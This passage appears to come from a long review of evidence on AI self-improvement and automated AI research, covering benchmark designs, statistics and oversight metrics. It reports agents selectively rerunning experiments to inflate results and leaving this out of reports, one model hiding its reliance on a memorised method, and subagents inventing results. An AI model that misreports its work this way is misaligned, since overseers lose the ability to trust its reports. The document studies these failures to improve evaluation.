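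After the first cycle, the researchers made two copies of the improved system. The original improver raised one copy's average score across four benchmarks by 4.9 points, and the revised improver raised the other's by 7.2 points on the same budget. The revised improver produced larger gains on every benchmark, with a lead ranging from 1.6 points on command-line tasks to 3.3 points on competition mathematics.

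These figures are averages over five seeds. By the formula above, five runs per improver can reliably detect a difference of 2.3 points only if σ is below about 1.3 points. The test also used a single starting system, which the original improver had produced.

*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (Yang and Xu, 2026) tested a less certain case. Its agent controls a simulated robot arm and learns by rewriting the rules and facts in its harness. The improver is a language model that follows a written method for turning failures into new rules, and it can also rewrite that method. At first it filled the method with operating instructions for this robot, so knowledge about the task ended up in the improver. None of these rewrites beat the original method. Yang and Xu then required the method to apply to any robot.

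One of the new rewrites produced harnesses that passed 112 of 144 trials, compared with 83 for the original method. But a nearly identical wording of the original had scored 117 in the first attempt, so the 83 may have been bad luck. To check, Yang and Xu ran each method three more times from the same starting harness. They gave each resulting harness 99 trials on kinds of task that the improver had never seen.

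| Method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42 | 82 | 42 | 166 |
| Rewritten | 79 | 84 | 66 | 229 |

An analysis that pools the individual trials puts the rewritten method ahead by 63 passes, with a 90% interval from 40 to 86. However, that interval ignores random variation between the three runs of each method. There are 20 ways to divide the six results into two groups of three, and three of them give one chosen group a total of at least 229. If the methods were equally good, the rewritten method would lead by at least this much 15% of the time. On a second set of tasks, the same calculation gives 10%.

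Even if all three runs of the rewritten method had beaten all three of the original, this test could not have given a figure below 5%, so three runs per improver are too few for strong evidence unless researchers assume more about how results vary. The rewritten method also failed a safety condition that Yang and Xu had set in advance. One of its harnesses let the gripper touch the table in two trials, while the original method's harnesses never did.

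Chen and colleagues list four more swap tests from September and October, and the later improver won in all of them. The tests of Sivia, a system that learns to draw, and MASS, in which one model acts as agent, evaluator and optimiser, matched the budgets. The tests of RSIFlow and the system described in *Drafting Agents, Not Just Tokens* did not clearly match them. MASS relies heavily on language-model judges, and its gains disappeared on two benchmarks with executable tests. All four papers claim a better improver, so favourable results are more likely among them than in a random sample of loops.

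An older result suggests that the outcome can depend on the underlying model. In 2024, the developers of STOP, a program that improves other programs, ran it on its own code. The improved version worked better than the original with GPT-4, but not with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral.

### What compounding would require

One successful swap test shows that an improver got better once. For compounding, each step has to be larger than the last. If *I*₀, *I*₁ and *I*₂ are successive improvers, the step from *I*₁ to *I*₂ must be larger than the step from *I*₀ to *I*₁ when all three work on the same system with the same budget:

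*g*(*s*, *I*₂) − *g*(*s*, *I*₁) > *g*(*s*, *I*₁) − *g*(*s*, *I*₀)

This is harder to detect than a single step. The difference between the two steps equals *g*(*s*, *I*₂) − 2*g*(*s*, *I*₁) + *g*(*s*, *I*₀). Its variance is 6σ²/*n*, compared with 2σ²/*n* for one step, so each improver needs three times as many runs. If σ equals the difference researchers want to detect, the total rises from 32 runs for an ordinary swap test to 144.

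"Better at making improvements" can be defined in more than one way. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) counts a successor as a recursive gain if, compared with the system that produced it, it achieves a larger further improvement with the same resources or the same improvement with less work. A successor can need less work without achieving a larger improvement, so researchers have to choose a definition before the test.

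Tan and colleagues continued their experiment for five cycles and describe the result as compounding. The path with the revised improver gained 26.2 points in total, against 20.7 for the path with the original, and its lead widened in every cycle. But its gain per cycle fell from 7.2 points in the second cycle to 1.4 in the fifth, while the original's fell from 4.9 to 0.7. The advantage from revising the improver therefore shrank from 2.3 points per cycle to 0.7. The lead kept growing because each cycle still added to it, which is accumulation rather than compounding.

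The advantage could have shrunk even if the improver kept getting better, because after the second cycle the two paths started from different systems, and both systems had less left to improve. To check, Tan and colleagues would have to restore the starting system from the second cycle and run the third, fourth and fifth improvers on it.

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* proposes a further test, which looks at how the improver gets better. An updated improver revises itself twice, once with everything it has learned and once with its newer knowledge withheld. If the first revision is the better improver, the newer knowledge has helped it improve itself. This works when the knowledge is stored in a separate memory, prompt or piece of code. If training has put the knowledge into the model's weights, researchers can withhold it only by going back to an earlier model, which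 also changes the improver they are trying to revise.

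## Test the systems on research questions whose answers they cannot have seen

Every loop described so far had a score to raise, but research usually starts without one. Someone has to choose a question, decide what evidence would answer it and notice when an approach has failed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that an agent can't learn to do these things by improving a fixed metric.

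A test of these skills needs questions whose answers the model hasn't seen, because a model that reproduces a result from its training data may appear to have discovered it. Researchers therefore use unpublished papers, private tasks or results that appeared after a model's training data ended.

### What Anthropic's internal tests leave out

Anthropic's code-speed test fixes the goal, the starting code and the correctness checks in advance. Claude's speedup on the test rose from about 3 times to about 52 times in under a year, and Anthropic considers Claude superhuman at this part of research. But the test can't show whether Claude would have chosen a useful experiment to speed up.

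In the company's other test, a model suggests the next step in a real investigation, which is closer to research judgement. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, made a better suggestion than the researcher at 51% of the 129 moments. Claude Mythos Preview did so at 64%. If the two results were independent, the rise of 13 points would be about two standard errors.

However, a score of 50% on this test doesn't mean that a model is as good as a person. The researcher had taken a detour at all 129 moments, and many sensible alternatives might beat a choice that went wrong. The judge also knew how the researcher's choice had turned out, but nobody tried the model's suggestion.

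Neither test covers the choice of what to investigate. Anthropic built a separate benchmark for this, called TASTE, from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The correct answer in each pair is the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that other researchers agree with these answers 77% of the time, so even a model with a good researcher's judgement would score well below 100%. The researchers' preferences also can't show which project would have succeeded.

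### Shadow evaluations

Conference peer review is a weak test of AI-written papers. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If 20 papers each have a 10% chance of acceptance, there is an 88% chance that at least one is accepted.

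Kirgis and colleagues therefore developed the shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of a strong paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The authors know the question in depth, and the agent can't look up what they found.

The team took its questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first was whether researchers can split a language model's "persona" into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The second was how to build a detector that raises an alarm when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate because the new data differ from its examples. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on model use, rented GPUs and web access. It ran in OpenClaw, a harness that works with models from different companies, and could get feedback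 from AI reviewers.

The authors rejected both papers, scoring the persona paper 2 and the tabular paper 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

The agents did all the engineering themselves, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty GPU machines. People intervened only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas, but the agents did worse once those hypotheses seemed to fail. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The tabular agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, using small or artificial tests, and then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the requested kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

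The AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again with a new approach, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Two rejections are weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed. Before the experiment, the median forecast among the team's collaborators was a 30% chance of at least a "weak accept". An agent with that success rate would fail twice in a row 49% of the time. The low scores and the logs are stronger evidence, since the same mistakes appear in both runs. The mistakes also appeared when the team repeated the tabular project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. That agent did find realistic data to test on, but it spent its full $3,000 budget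 in just over two days and left too little money for larger experiments.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Members of the core team were also known to doubt that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The team published the reviews, and the logs for the paper that is now public, so others can check their interpretation. The setup may also have contributed to one of the failures, because it required the agents to produce a paper and didn't let them report that they had no good answer.

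### InnovationEval

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, measures agents against a published result instead of using human graders. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its test, InnovationEval, in which agents try to invent a training method. Epoch then compares the gain from their method with the gain from a human-made method the agents have never seen. The human-made method in the first version was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access.

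GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. The figure dropped to 15% when Epoch compared scores at similar training times and counted only the part of the method that fell within the task's scope. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

These results show that the agents didn't match one successful paper, which is a demanding standard. Human researchers who try to invent a training method often fail too, and their failures rarely become papers. To learn whether the agents were worse than people, Epoch would need to give human researchers the same task and budget.

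Some of the shortfall may also have nothing to do with invention. Owen and Bye report that even agents that had the SDPO paper, or had probably memorised it, didn't match the original score. If an agent with the paper could reach only 60% of the gain in this setup, an agent that reached 15% without it would have achieved a quarter of what was attainable. Kirgis and colleagues also report that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI R&D, so Anthropic's own staff may have access to a better research agent than Epoch did.

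### When agents overstate their findings

Both agents in InnovationEval made their methods look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs and benefiting from the random variation between them. In its transcript, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's report left them out. The same lucky selection occurs in a null loop, where the best of ten runs of a method that does nothing will, on average, score about 1.5 standard deviations above the true score.

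The reports also made the methods seem newer than they were. They explained the mechanisms at length but barely mentioned the earlier work the agents had relied on. None of this required a false statement, so a reader who checked each sentence could still be misled.

The agents in the shadow evaluations, by contrast, began with ambitious claims and withdrew them when the evidence didn't hold up. Their subagents, which carried out parts of the work, invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent, which had been told to check their work, caught every case. The tabular agent still drew too broad a conclusion from its evidence, but it didn't hide the experiments behind that conclusion.

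The difference may be because InnovationEval gave agents a number to raise, while the shadow evaluations had reviewers who criticised weak evidence. The models, harnesses and tasks also differed, so this is only a guess. Evaluators can guard against overstatement by requiring a list of every run and rerunning the main experiment with new random seeds. A second reader can search the literature for the supposed innovation. These checks take time, which reduces the benefit of handing over the project.

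### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the choice of experiments from the ability to carry them out. It divides research taste into picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, and tests the last two. In each of its eight private tasks, a "Researcher" tries to get the best score on a given problem, such as choosing training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. The Researcher describes each experiment in words, and a separate "Coder", always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results.

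Each attempt can use one H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU, for 40 hours and can last up to 120 hours in total. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models, with six runs per task. They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who had the same Coder and budget but no AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results.

The main measure is the compute multiplier:

multiplier = expert's GPU-hours / model's GPU-hours to reach the same score

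The multiplier is the expert's time divided by the model's time to reach the same score, which is the lower of their two final scores. If the expert finishes with 80 points after 40 hours and the model reaches 80 after 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one task, but excluding that task for everyone barely changes the result.

The expert figure for each task is the best attempt by any of the experts, while the model's is an average over its runs, so its lead over a typical expert was probably larger. The model's runs cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's attempt. The model's lead on these tasks is fairly secure, but the wide interval leaves its size uncertain.

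Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3.0 months, compared with every 14 months before. But the models' final scores relative to the experts', ignoring how much compute the models needed, have doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration.

These two trends can both be right because scores rise more slowly as a run goes on. Suppose a score grows with the fifth root of the GPU-hours. A model that finishes 15% above the expert reaches the expert's final score after about 20 of its 40 hours, since 1.15⁵ is about 2. Its small lead in the final score gives a multiplier of 2. If the score grew with the square root of the GPU-hours, the same lead would give a multiplier of only about 1.3. Some of the apparent acceleration may therefore come from models reaching scores at which each further gain takes much more compute, rather than from faster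 improvement in their research taste. Even so, the multiplier is the more useful measure for a company that is short of chips, because it shows how much less compute the model needs to match the expert.

TasteVal still gives the Researcher a reliable score after each experiment. To see how much this helps, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the metric and the validation data on four tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had kept their metric, so a fair comparison might give the models higher multipliers. Both models usually built their own tests, but Opus 4.5's tests often predicted the real score poorly.

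The models also handled noise worse than the best experts did. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts with the strongest runs first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed.

TasteVal classified 540 model submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. Most of the better ones combined existing methods. The experts invented nothing either. Of their submissions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% modified a known part. TasteVal therefore shows that models can beat experts at the kind of work experts do in 40 GPU-hours. It doesn't show whether the models would fall behind on a problem that needs a new idea.

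### How the results fit together

The tests leave different amounts of the research to the AI system.

| Test | What people provide | What the AI system decides | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code speed | Goal, starting code, checks and metric | How to change the code | Claude Opus 4; Claude Mythos Preview | About 3 times faster; about 52 times faster |
| Next step | A project in progress | One suggestion | Claude Opus 4.5; Claude Mythos Preview | Better than the researcher at 51% and 64% of detours |
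| TasteVal | Problem, metric and a Coder | Which experiments to run and what they mean | 20 models; Claude Opus 5.5 was best | 2.3 times the experts' compute efficiency |
| InnovationEval | Goal, metric and a method to beat | Idea, code, experiments and report | GPT-5.6 Sol; Claude Fable 5 | 15% of SDPO's gain; no gain |
| Shadow evaluation | Question and a standard for the paper | Nearly everything else, including what counts as evidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | Both papers rejected |

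Results get worse towards the bottom of the table, but the models there are not the newest. Claude Opus 4.8, however, took part in two of the tests. As a Researcher in TasteVal, it was roughly level with the best experts, with a multiplier of 0.84 (interval 0.45 to 1.78). In the shadow evaluations, it produced two papers that experts firmly rejected. A difference between models therefore can't explain this contrast.

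The difference in results could still have several causes. In the shadow evaluations, the agent had no metric, had to manage a longer project and had to write a publishable paper, which was judged against months of work by a research team. The TasteVal experts had a few days. TasteVal's trial without a metric changed only the information about scoring, so it is better evidence for the effect of removing the metric, despite its small sample.

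Even in the shadow evaluations, the agents did not choose their research question. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes agents that chose their own questions and wrote five papers. Two AI models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, reviewed each paper twice. Gemini considered all five good enough for a workshop, while Muse called most of them borderline. Both gave higher marks for correctness than for novelty, and in 19 of the 20 reviews they found the main answer partly predictable from the study's design. Human experts might be harsher, since in the shadow evaluations the agents' own reviewer mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the authors rejected outright.

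### The newest models

Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluation on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, but no results appear to be public as of December 2026. Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier in TasteVal is 2.7 times that of Opus 4.8, so the August result may not hold for current models.

Two rejections are compatible with a wide range of success rates, and a larger set of papers would narrow it. If an agent fails on all *n* independent papers, the highest success rate still compatible with this result at the 95% level is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). This is 78% for two papers, 26% for ten and 10% for 29. Each paper needs authors who are willing to spend days grading, so an evaluation of that size would take a lot of researchers' time.

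Researchers also can't simply reuse old questions to test new models. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score in InnovationEval, but its training data probably included the SDPO paper. It searched the starting code for "SDPO" and built its method on a partial version of the technique, but did not disclose this in its report. Claude Fable 5.1, which also seemed to have seen the paper in training, tried the technique and dropped it after several failed experiments. The persona paper from the shadow evaluations is now public too. A valid rerun needs a new, unpublished question. Ideally, the older model should attempt it as well, so that a difference in difficulty isn't mistaken for progress.

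Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested these two very recent models and four others on real tasks from Epoch's ordinary work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. This suggests that high benchmark scores still don't guarantee dependable work, but it isn't a test of original AI research.

### Whether AI has to do whole projects to speed up research

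An agent that can't complete a research project may still save researchers a lot of time. The essay *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* argues that companies can automate the slow parts of a researcher's day without knowing how to train a model to have good ideas. These parts include turning instructions into code, running experiments, finding bugs and noticing anomalies in data. Companies can collect training examples of such work from their own staff. If automating it shortens the time between an idea and its result, research speeds up, but a test of whether agents can complete projects on their own won't detect the speedup.

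Claude Fable 5 failed to invent a useful training method in InnovationEval, but it helped people with a more limited research task. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people who used Fable 5 to speed up a training script needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic goes further and argues that progress would keep compounding even if Claude never developed good research taste. People would spend most of their time setting directions, which the company estimates is a single-digit percentage of the work, and Claude would do the rest. Kirgis and colleagues accept that faster progress may not require open-ended research. They don't know how much of the work at leading companies depends on it and how much consists of improving well-specified metrics.

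The reply is that the steps people still have to do will limit how fast research can go. By Amdahl's law, if those steps take 5% of the time now and everything else becomes instant, research can be at most 20 times faster. But the shadow evaluations suggest that people would also have to redesign weak experiments and decide when to abandon an approach. If people's steps then take 30% of the time in total, the limit is 3.3 times. So the disagreement is largely about the size of that share, which none of these tests measures.

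Chips impose another limit. Suppose a laboratory's GPUs sit idle 40% of the time because the next experiment isn't ready. Perfect engineering could allow 1.7 times as many experiments, but after that the laboratory would need more chips or have to learn more from each experiment. *TastyBench*, an earlier attempt to measure research taste, accepts that automated engineering alone could bring a worrying speed-up, but argues that taste matters because it multiplies what researchers get from their compute. If TasteVal's multiplier of 2.3 carried over to a leading laboratory, better experiments would be worth as much as making every chip 2.3 times faster.

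The human share also affects whether the loop can sustain itself. Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an economic model by Cunningham and colleagues. A key quantity in the model is the return to researcher quality, which is how much progress increases when researchers get better. Cunningham and colleagues estimate this return at between 0.15 and 0.3. With full automation, progress sustains itself if the return is above about 0.21. If a third of research spending still goes to people, progress sustains itself only if the return is in the upper half of the estimated range, and not at all once experiments take up more than about 30% of spending.

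The thresholds in this calculation are very uncertain because it extrapolates a trend from small tasks on one GPU to the largest training projects. But it shows how both sides could be partly right, because automating the engineering could make research several times faster without starting a loop that keeps accelerating.

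## Find out whether researchers use and trust the outputs

An AI system saves researchers time only if someone can act on what it produces. If an agent writes an analysis overnight and a researcher spends the next day redoing it, the agent hasn't sped up the research.

When a company says that its researchers rely on AI, it may mean that they use the outputs (adoption), that they check the outputs less than before (trust), or that they check less and errors don't rise (warranted reliance). Adoption is easy to count, but a company can also order its staff to adopt a tool. Trust may grow because the outputs have improved, or because people are busy and nothing has gone wrong yet. The time saved on checking is a real gain only if the reliance is warranted.

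### What checking does to a speedup

Suppose each task in a set takes a person 10 hours. An AI system does each one in minutes, but a person needs 3 hours to check each result and has to redo a fifth of the tasks by hand. The average human time per task is 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 5 hours, so the speedup is 2. A faster AI system wouldn't help, because all five hours are human work. If checking takes 1 hour and people redo only a tenth of the tasks, the human time falls to 2 hours and the speedup rises to 5.

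These figures leave out the errors that nobody catches. If 3% of outputs contain one, and each costs 50 hours to deal with later, they add 1.5 hours per task and the speedup drops from 5 to 2.9. In general,

speedup = *H* / (*c* + *rH* + *eL*)

where *H* is the time the task takes by hand, *c* the time to check the AI's version, *r* the share of tasks that people redo, *e* the share of outputs with an undetected error and *L* the hours that each such error costs. People also make mistakes that nobody catches, and a fair comparison adds their cost to *H*. If 1% of the work done by hand contains an error of the same kind, the task really costs 10.5 hours without AI, and the speedup is 3.

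Suppose a company's records show checking time falling from 3 hours to 1 and the share of redone tasks falling from a fifth to a tenth. The AI may have improved, or a fifth of the outputs may still be faulty and hurried reviewers may now miss half of the faults. In the second case, a tenth of all outputs would go into use with an error, adding an average of 5 hours per task. Each task would then take an average of 7 hours of human time, and the speedup would be 1.4, compared with 2 under careful checking.

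How much checking people can safely drop depends on how much time is lost when an error is missed. In the example, lighter checking saves 3 hours per task, and the saving disappears once the additional missed errors waste 3 hours per task. The last column of the table shows how many randomly chosen outputs the company would have to audit thoroughly, without finding an error, to be 95% confident that the error rate is below this break-even rate.

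| Cost of a missed error | Error rate that cancels the saving | Error-free outputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours, such as a wrong chart in an internal note | 60% | 4 |
| 50 hours, such as a bug that spoils a week of experiments | 6% | 49 |
| 500 hours, such as faulty data in a large training run | 0.6% | 498 |

A team can therefore learn within days that it no longer needs to check charts, but fifty good results in a row would not justify skipping checks on training data.

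### What an organisation can record

Most companies that develop software already keep some records that help show how much researchers rely on AI outputs. Each measure in these records can improve for reasons unrelated to the quality of the AI's work.

| Record | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of changes accepted | Whether people use the output | It rises when reviewers get careless or when people give the AI easier tasks |
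| Human interventions per task | How much help an agent needs | It falls when people stop watching, and some interventions are only changes of mind |
| Review time | The cost of checking | It falls with haste as well as with justified trust |
| Reversals | Errors that people found after accepting a change | New changes have had less time to fail, and a change is hard to undo once other work depends on it |
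| Later incidents | Errors that did damage | They are rare, come late and may have several causes |
| Results reproduced | Whether a finding holds up | Running the same code again reproduces its bugs, and people choose which results to repeat |

Readers can learn little about errors from the first three records without comparing them with the last three. Reversal rates are also comparable only between changes that people have had the same amount of time to reverse. If people reverse 4% of changes within a year but only 1% within a month, last month's changes will look four times as reliable as last year's even if nothing has improved.

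*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics, several of which concern oversight. Oversight here means that people understand the research process and use that understanding to control it. The "oversight gap" is the difference between the oversight the work needs and the oversight it gets. Faster agents can widen this gap even if they make no more errors per task than people do, because they produce more code, experiments and decisions to review.

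The metric that comes closest to measuring warranted reliance is the defect rate in a random sample of past AI outputs, such as code changes, analyses of experiments or logs from a monitored training run. For each output, the company records who reviewed it and how, what defects it had, how serious they were and when someone found them. It then compares defect rates across levels of review. Chan and colleagues warn that "human review" can mean anything from a glance to a detailed audit, and that people may disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific analysis. A company's checks may also catch human mistakes more reliably than AI mistakes, in which case the AI's work will appear to have fewer defects than it does.

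The comparison can also mislead because reviewers look hardest at the changes that worry them most. Heavily reviewed changes may therefore contain more defects than those nobody read, which could make review look useless even if it works. A company can avoid this problem by assigning outputs to light or full review at random and then auditing all of them in the same way. To detect a rise in missed errors from 3% to 6% with 80% probability, it would need about 750 outputs in each group. At three hours per audit, that is about 4,500 hours of work, or more than two years for one person. A large developer could do this for code changes, but few developers have enough whole research projects to run the same test on those.

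Time-tracking software can measure time spent on review with less effort. Chan and colleagues suggest that an AI system could sort the activity on a researcher's screen into categories such as writing code, directing agents and reviewing their output. The software would miss time spent thinking away from the screen, and it can't distinguish close reading from scrolling. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) includes a measure of how the company's researchers spend their time. Such figures are most useful alongside defect rates for the same period, because a fall in reviewing time is good news only if defects have not risen.

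Chan and colleagues propose a short survey for each major decision, such as launching a training run. Respondents would report whether AI supplied the options, analysed the data or drafted the memo, whether people adopted its recommendation without much change, and what oversight they exercised. Respondents may play down the AI's part to protect their reputations, and heavy use of AI doesn't show whether the decision was good or bad. A list of the actions that agents may take without human approval is harder to misreport, since it records what the company has decided to permit, but it doesn't show whether the company was wise to permit them.

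They also want companies to count attempts by AI systems to subvert the research, for example by sabotaging an experiment or hiding a failure. This count is the hardest to interpret because it goes up when a company improves its monitoring, stays low if the systems evade detection, and depends on whether evaluators class an odd action as subversion or as a misread instruction.

Chan and colleagues advise companies that the surveys, time tracking and permission lists are the easiest oversight metrics to start with, and that the study of defects takes the most effort. The figures companies can publish soonest will therefore mostly describe adoption and trust.

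### Anthropic's success rate

Anthropic's best-known figure of this kind is Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks, where the engineer isn't sure in advance what the answer looks like. That rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also reports that, over the past year, its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often.

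A separate copy of Claude decides which sessions succeeded. It counts a session if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections. This is a sensible way to grade thousands of sessions, but a session with a bug can count as a success if the user doesn't notice the bug and so doesn't correct it. The judge may overlook the same bug, since it belongs to the same family of models as the agent. Engineers could look for these missed bugs by auditing a random sample of "successful" sessions some months later, when hidden faults have had time to appear. The success rate can also change because the tasks change. Anthropic notes that shifts in workload can move the rate in the short run, and people may learn which problems to hand to the agent.

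These effects probably can't fully explain a rise of 50 points, so it is fair to conclude that Claude became much more useful for difficult coding, though the exact rate is uncertain.

Even taken at face value, 76% leaves a lot of human work. If people had to redo the other 24% of tasks by hand, the speedup could not exceed 1/0.24, or about 4.2, even if checking took no time. Correcting a failed attempt usually takes less time than starting again, which would raise the limit. Time spent checking would lower it, especially when failures are hard to recognise. A crash is obvious without review, but a plausible analysis with the wrong control group looks like a success, so someone has to check every analysis to find the bad ones.

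Code that works may still be unusable. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' own tests on 38% of the issues it attempted in real software projects, but reviewers who read some of its changes found none ready to merge. The sample was small and the model is now old, but tests still check only what code does, and maintainers also have to understand it, document it and build on it.

Anthropic also separates these two standards. It says that Claude's code works, but that its staff don't fully agree on whether the code is good. Many of them think it was worse than human-written code in late 2025 and about equal by the middle of 2026, and the company expects it to be better within a year. These are opinions from the developer's own staff, some of whom no longer write code themselves. A blind comparison would be stronger evidence. Engineers would extend or repair code without knowing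 who wrote it, and the company would record how long the work took and how many bugs it introduced.

### Shares of the work at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI

*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) covered Anthropic's September figure as a measure of the pace of AI development. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it under supervision, and the task can still need hours of review. Without the review times for these tasks and a record of how often researchers reversed Claude's work, the figure doesn't show how much time Claude saved or how many errors it made.

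Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations about as much access as its own risk assessors have, so that they can check such numbers and report incidents. That would make the numbers more credible but might not make them easy to interpret. METR saw much more of Anthropic's internal evidence than the public has, and found that much of the evidence the company later redacted had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it.

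The share of code that AI writes can be much larger than the share of work that people delegate to it. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese overview of the field, reports that AI writes more than 75% of Google's production code, but that people had little involvement in only 11.9% of the company's pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). If all changes were the same size, those pull requests would contain 11.9% of the code, so at least 63% of all the code would be written by AI with substantial human involvement. Changes vary in size, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that people at Google still take part in most of what AI writes.

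The authorship figure also depends on what Google counts. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues cited its parent company, Alphabet, for a 50% share of *new* code. The two shares may cover different code, so the difference between them isn't a reliable measure of growth.

OpenAI's agents are more reliable on some types of task than others. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that without human help, the agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed about 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the process of running a trained model.

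An average over these tasks would be a poor guide to what to delegate. In the earlier example of a 10-hour task that takes 3 hours to check, a success rate of 79% means the researcher spends 3 + 0.21 × 10 = 5.1 hours on average, so delegation roughly doubles their speed. With a success rate of 25%, the researcher spends 3 + 0.75 × 10 = 10.5 hours, which is longer than writing the code without the agent. OpenAI's real tasks differ in length and in how easily people can check them, but a company can slow itself down if it trusts agents with tasks they do badly because they do other tasks well.

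Some evidence suggests that researchers adjust their checking to the task. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. For the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request called for more scientific expertise. This could be because they knew where the system was likely to fail, or because more expert work needs more refinement. The messages don't show whether the scientists found the errors, checked answers outside the chat (for example, by working through a derivation on paper) or gave up on an answer. All three authors have ties to OpenAI, and academic scientists may work differently from researchers at an AI company.

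### When AI does the checking

If human review limits the speed of research, the obvious response is to have AI systems do more of the reviewing. Anthropic now has its Claude reviewer read proposed code changes before they merge. By one estimate, it would have caught a third of the bugs behind past incidents, which is encouraging because earlier checks had missed them all.

In the example with 1 hour of checking, a reviewer that caught a third of the missed errors would cut them from 3% of outputs to 2%. This would save half an hour per task and raise the speedup from 2.9 to 3.3. The benefit would vanish if the reviewer raised two false alarms per task and each took a person 15 minutes to dismiss. A company that reports how many bugs its reviewer catches should therefore also report how often it flags sound code.

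The estimate may also not hold for future bugs. According to Anthropic, its engineers wrote the code behind the past incidents, but Claude now writes most of the company's code. A reviewer built on the same model that wrote the code may miss the mistakes that model makes. Anthropic could test this by comparing the share of later bugs the reviewer had flagged in human-written code with the share it had flagged in Claude-written code.

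Automated checking takes little human time but can use a lot of computing power. *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) measures this computing use for agents that try to improve as they work through a series of tasks. The "tax" is the number of tokens used to produce and test improvements rather than to do the tasks. The researchers ran six methods, each with two models, on 105 tasks in software repositories and 89 command-line tasks. They scored every task before the agent could learn from it, so no agent got credit for repeating a task it had already studied.

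Three of the methods rewrite the agent's skills or harness and test the new versions by rerunning recent tasks. A much simpler method, called SRN, keeps one page of notes, limited to 2,048 tokens. After every four tasks, the model reads excerpts from its failures and revises the notes, which the agent then uses without any testing. The table gives the average accuracy over the four combinations of model and task series, and the total tokens used to do the tasks and improve the agent.

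| Method | Average accuracy | Total tokens (billions) | Share of the tax spent on verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 54.5% | 0.93 | – |
| ReasoningBank (a memory of strategies) | 53.6% | 1.00 | 0% |
| Meta-Harness | 57.1% | 2.55 | 74.8% |
| EvoSkill | 55.4% | 3.04 | 78.1% |
| RRSI | 55.0% | 2.73 | 93.6% |
| SRN (one page of notes) | 59.2% | 0.95 | 0% |

The three token-intensive methods used about three times as many tokens as the notes and did no better. In one of the four settings, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens retesting versions it already had and 182 million on the tasks themselves. For each of the three methods, between 24% and 53% of the token overhead went to versions that no later task used.

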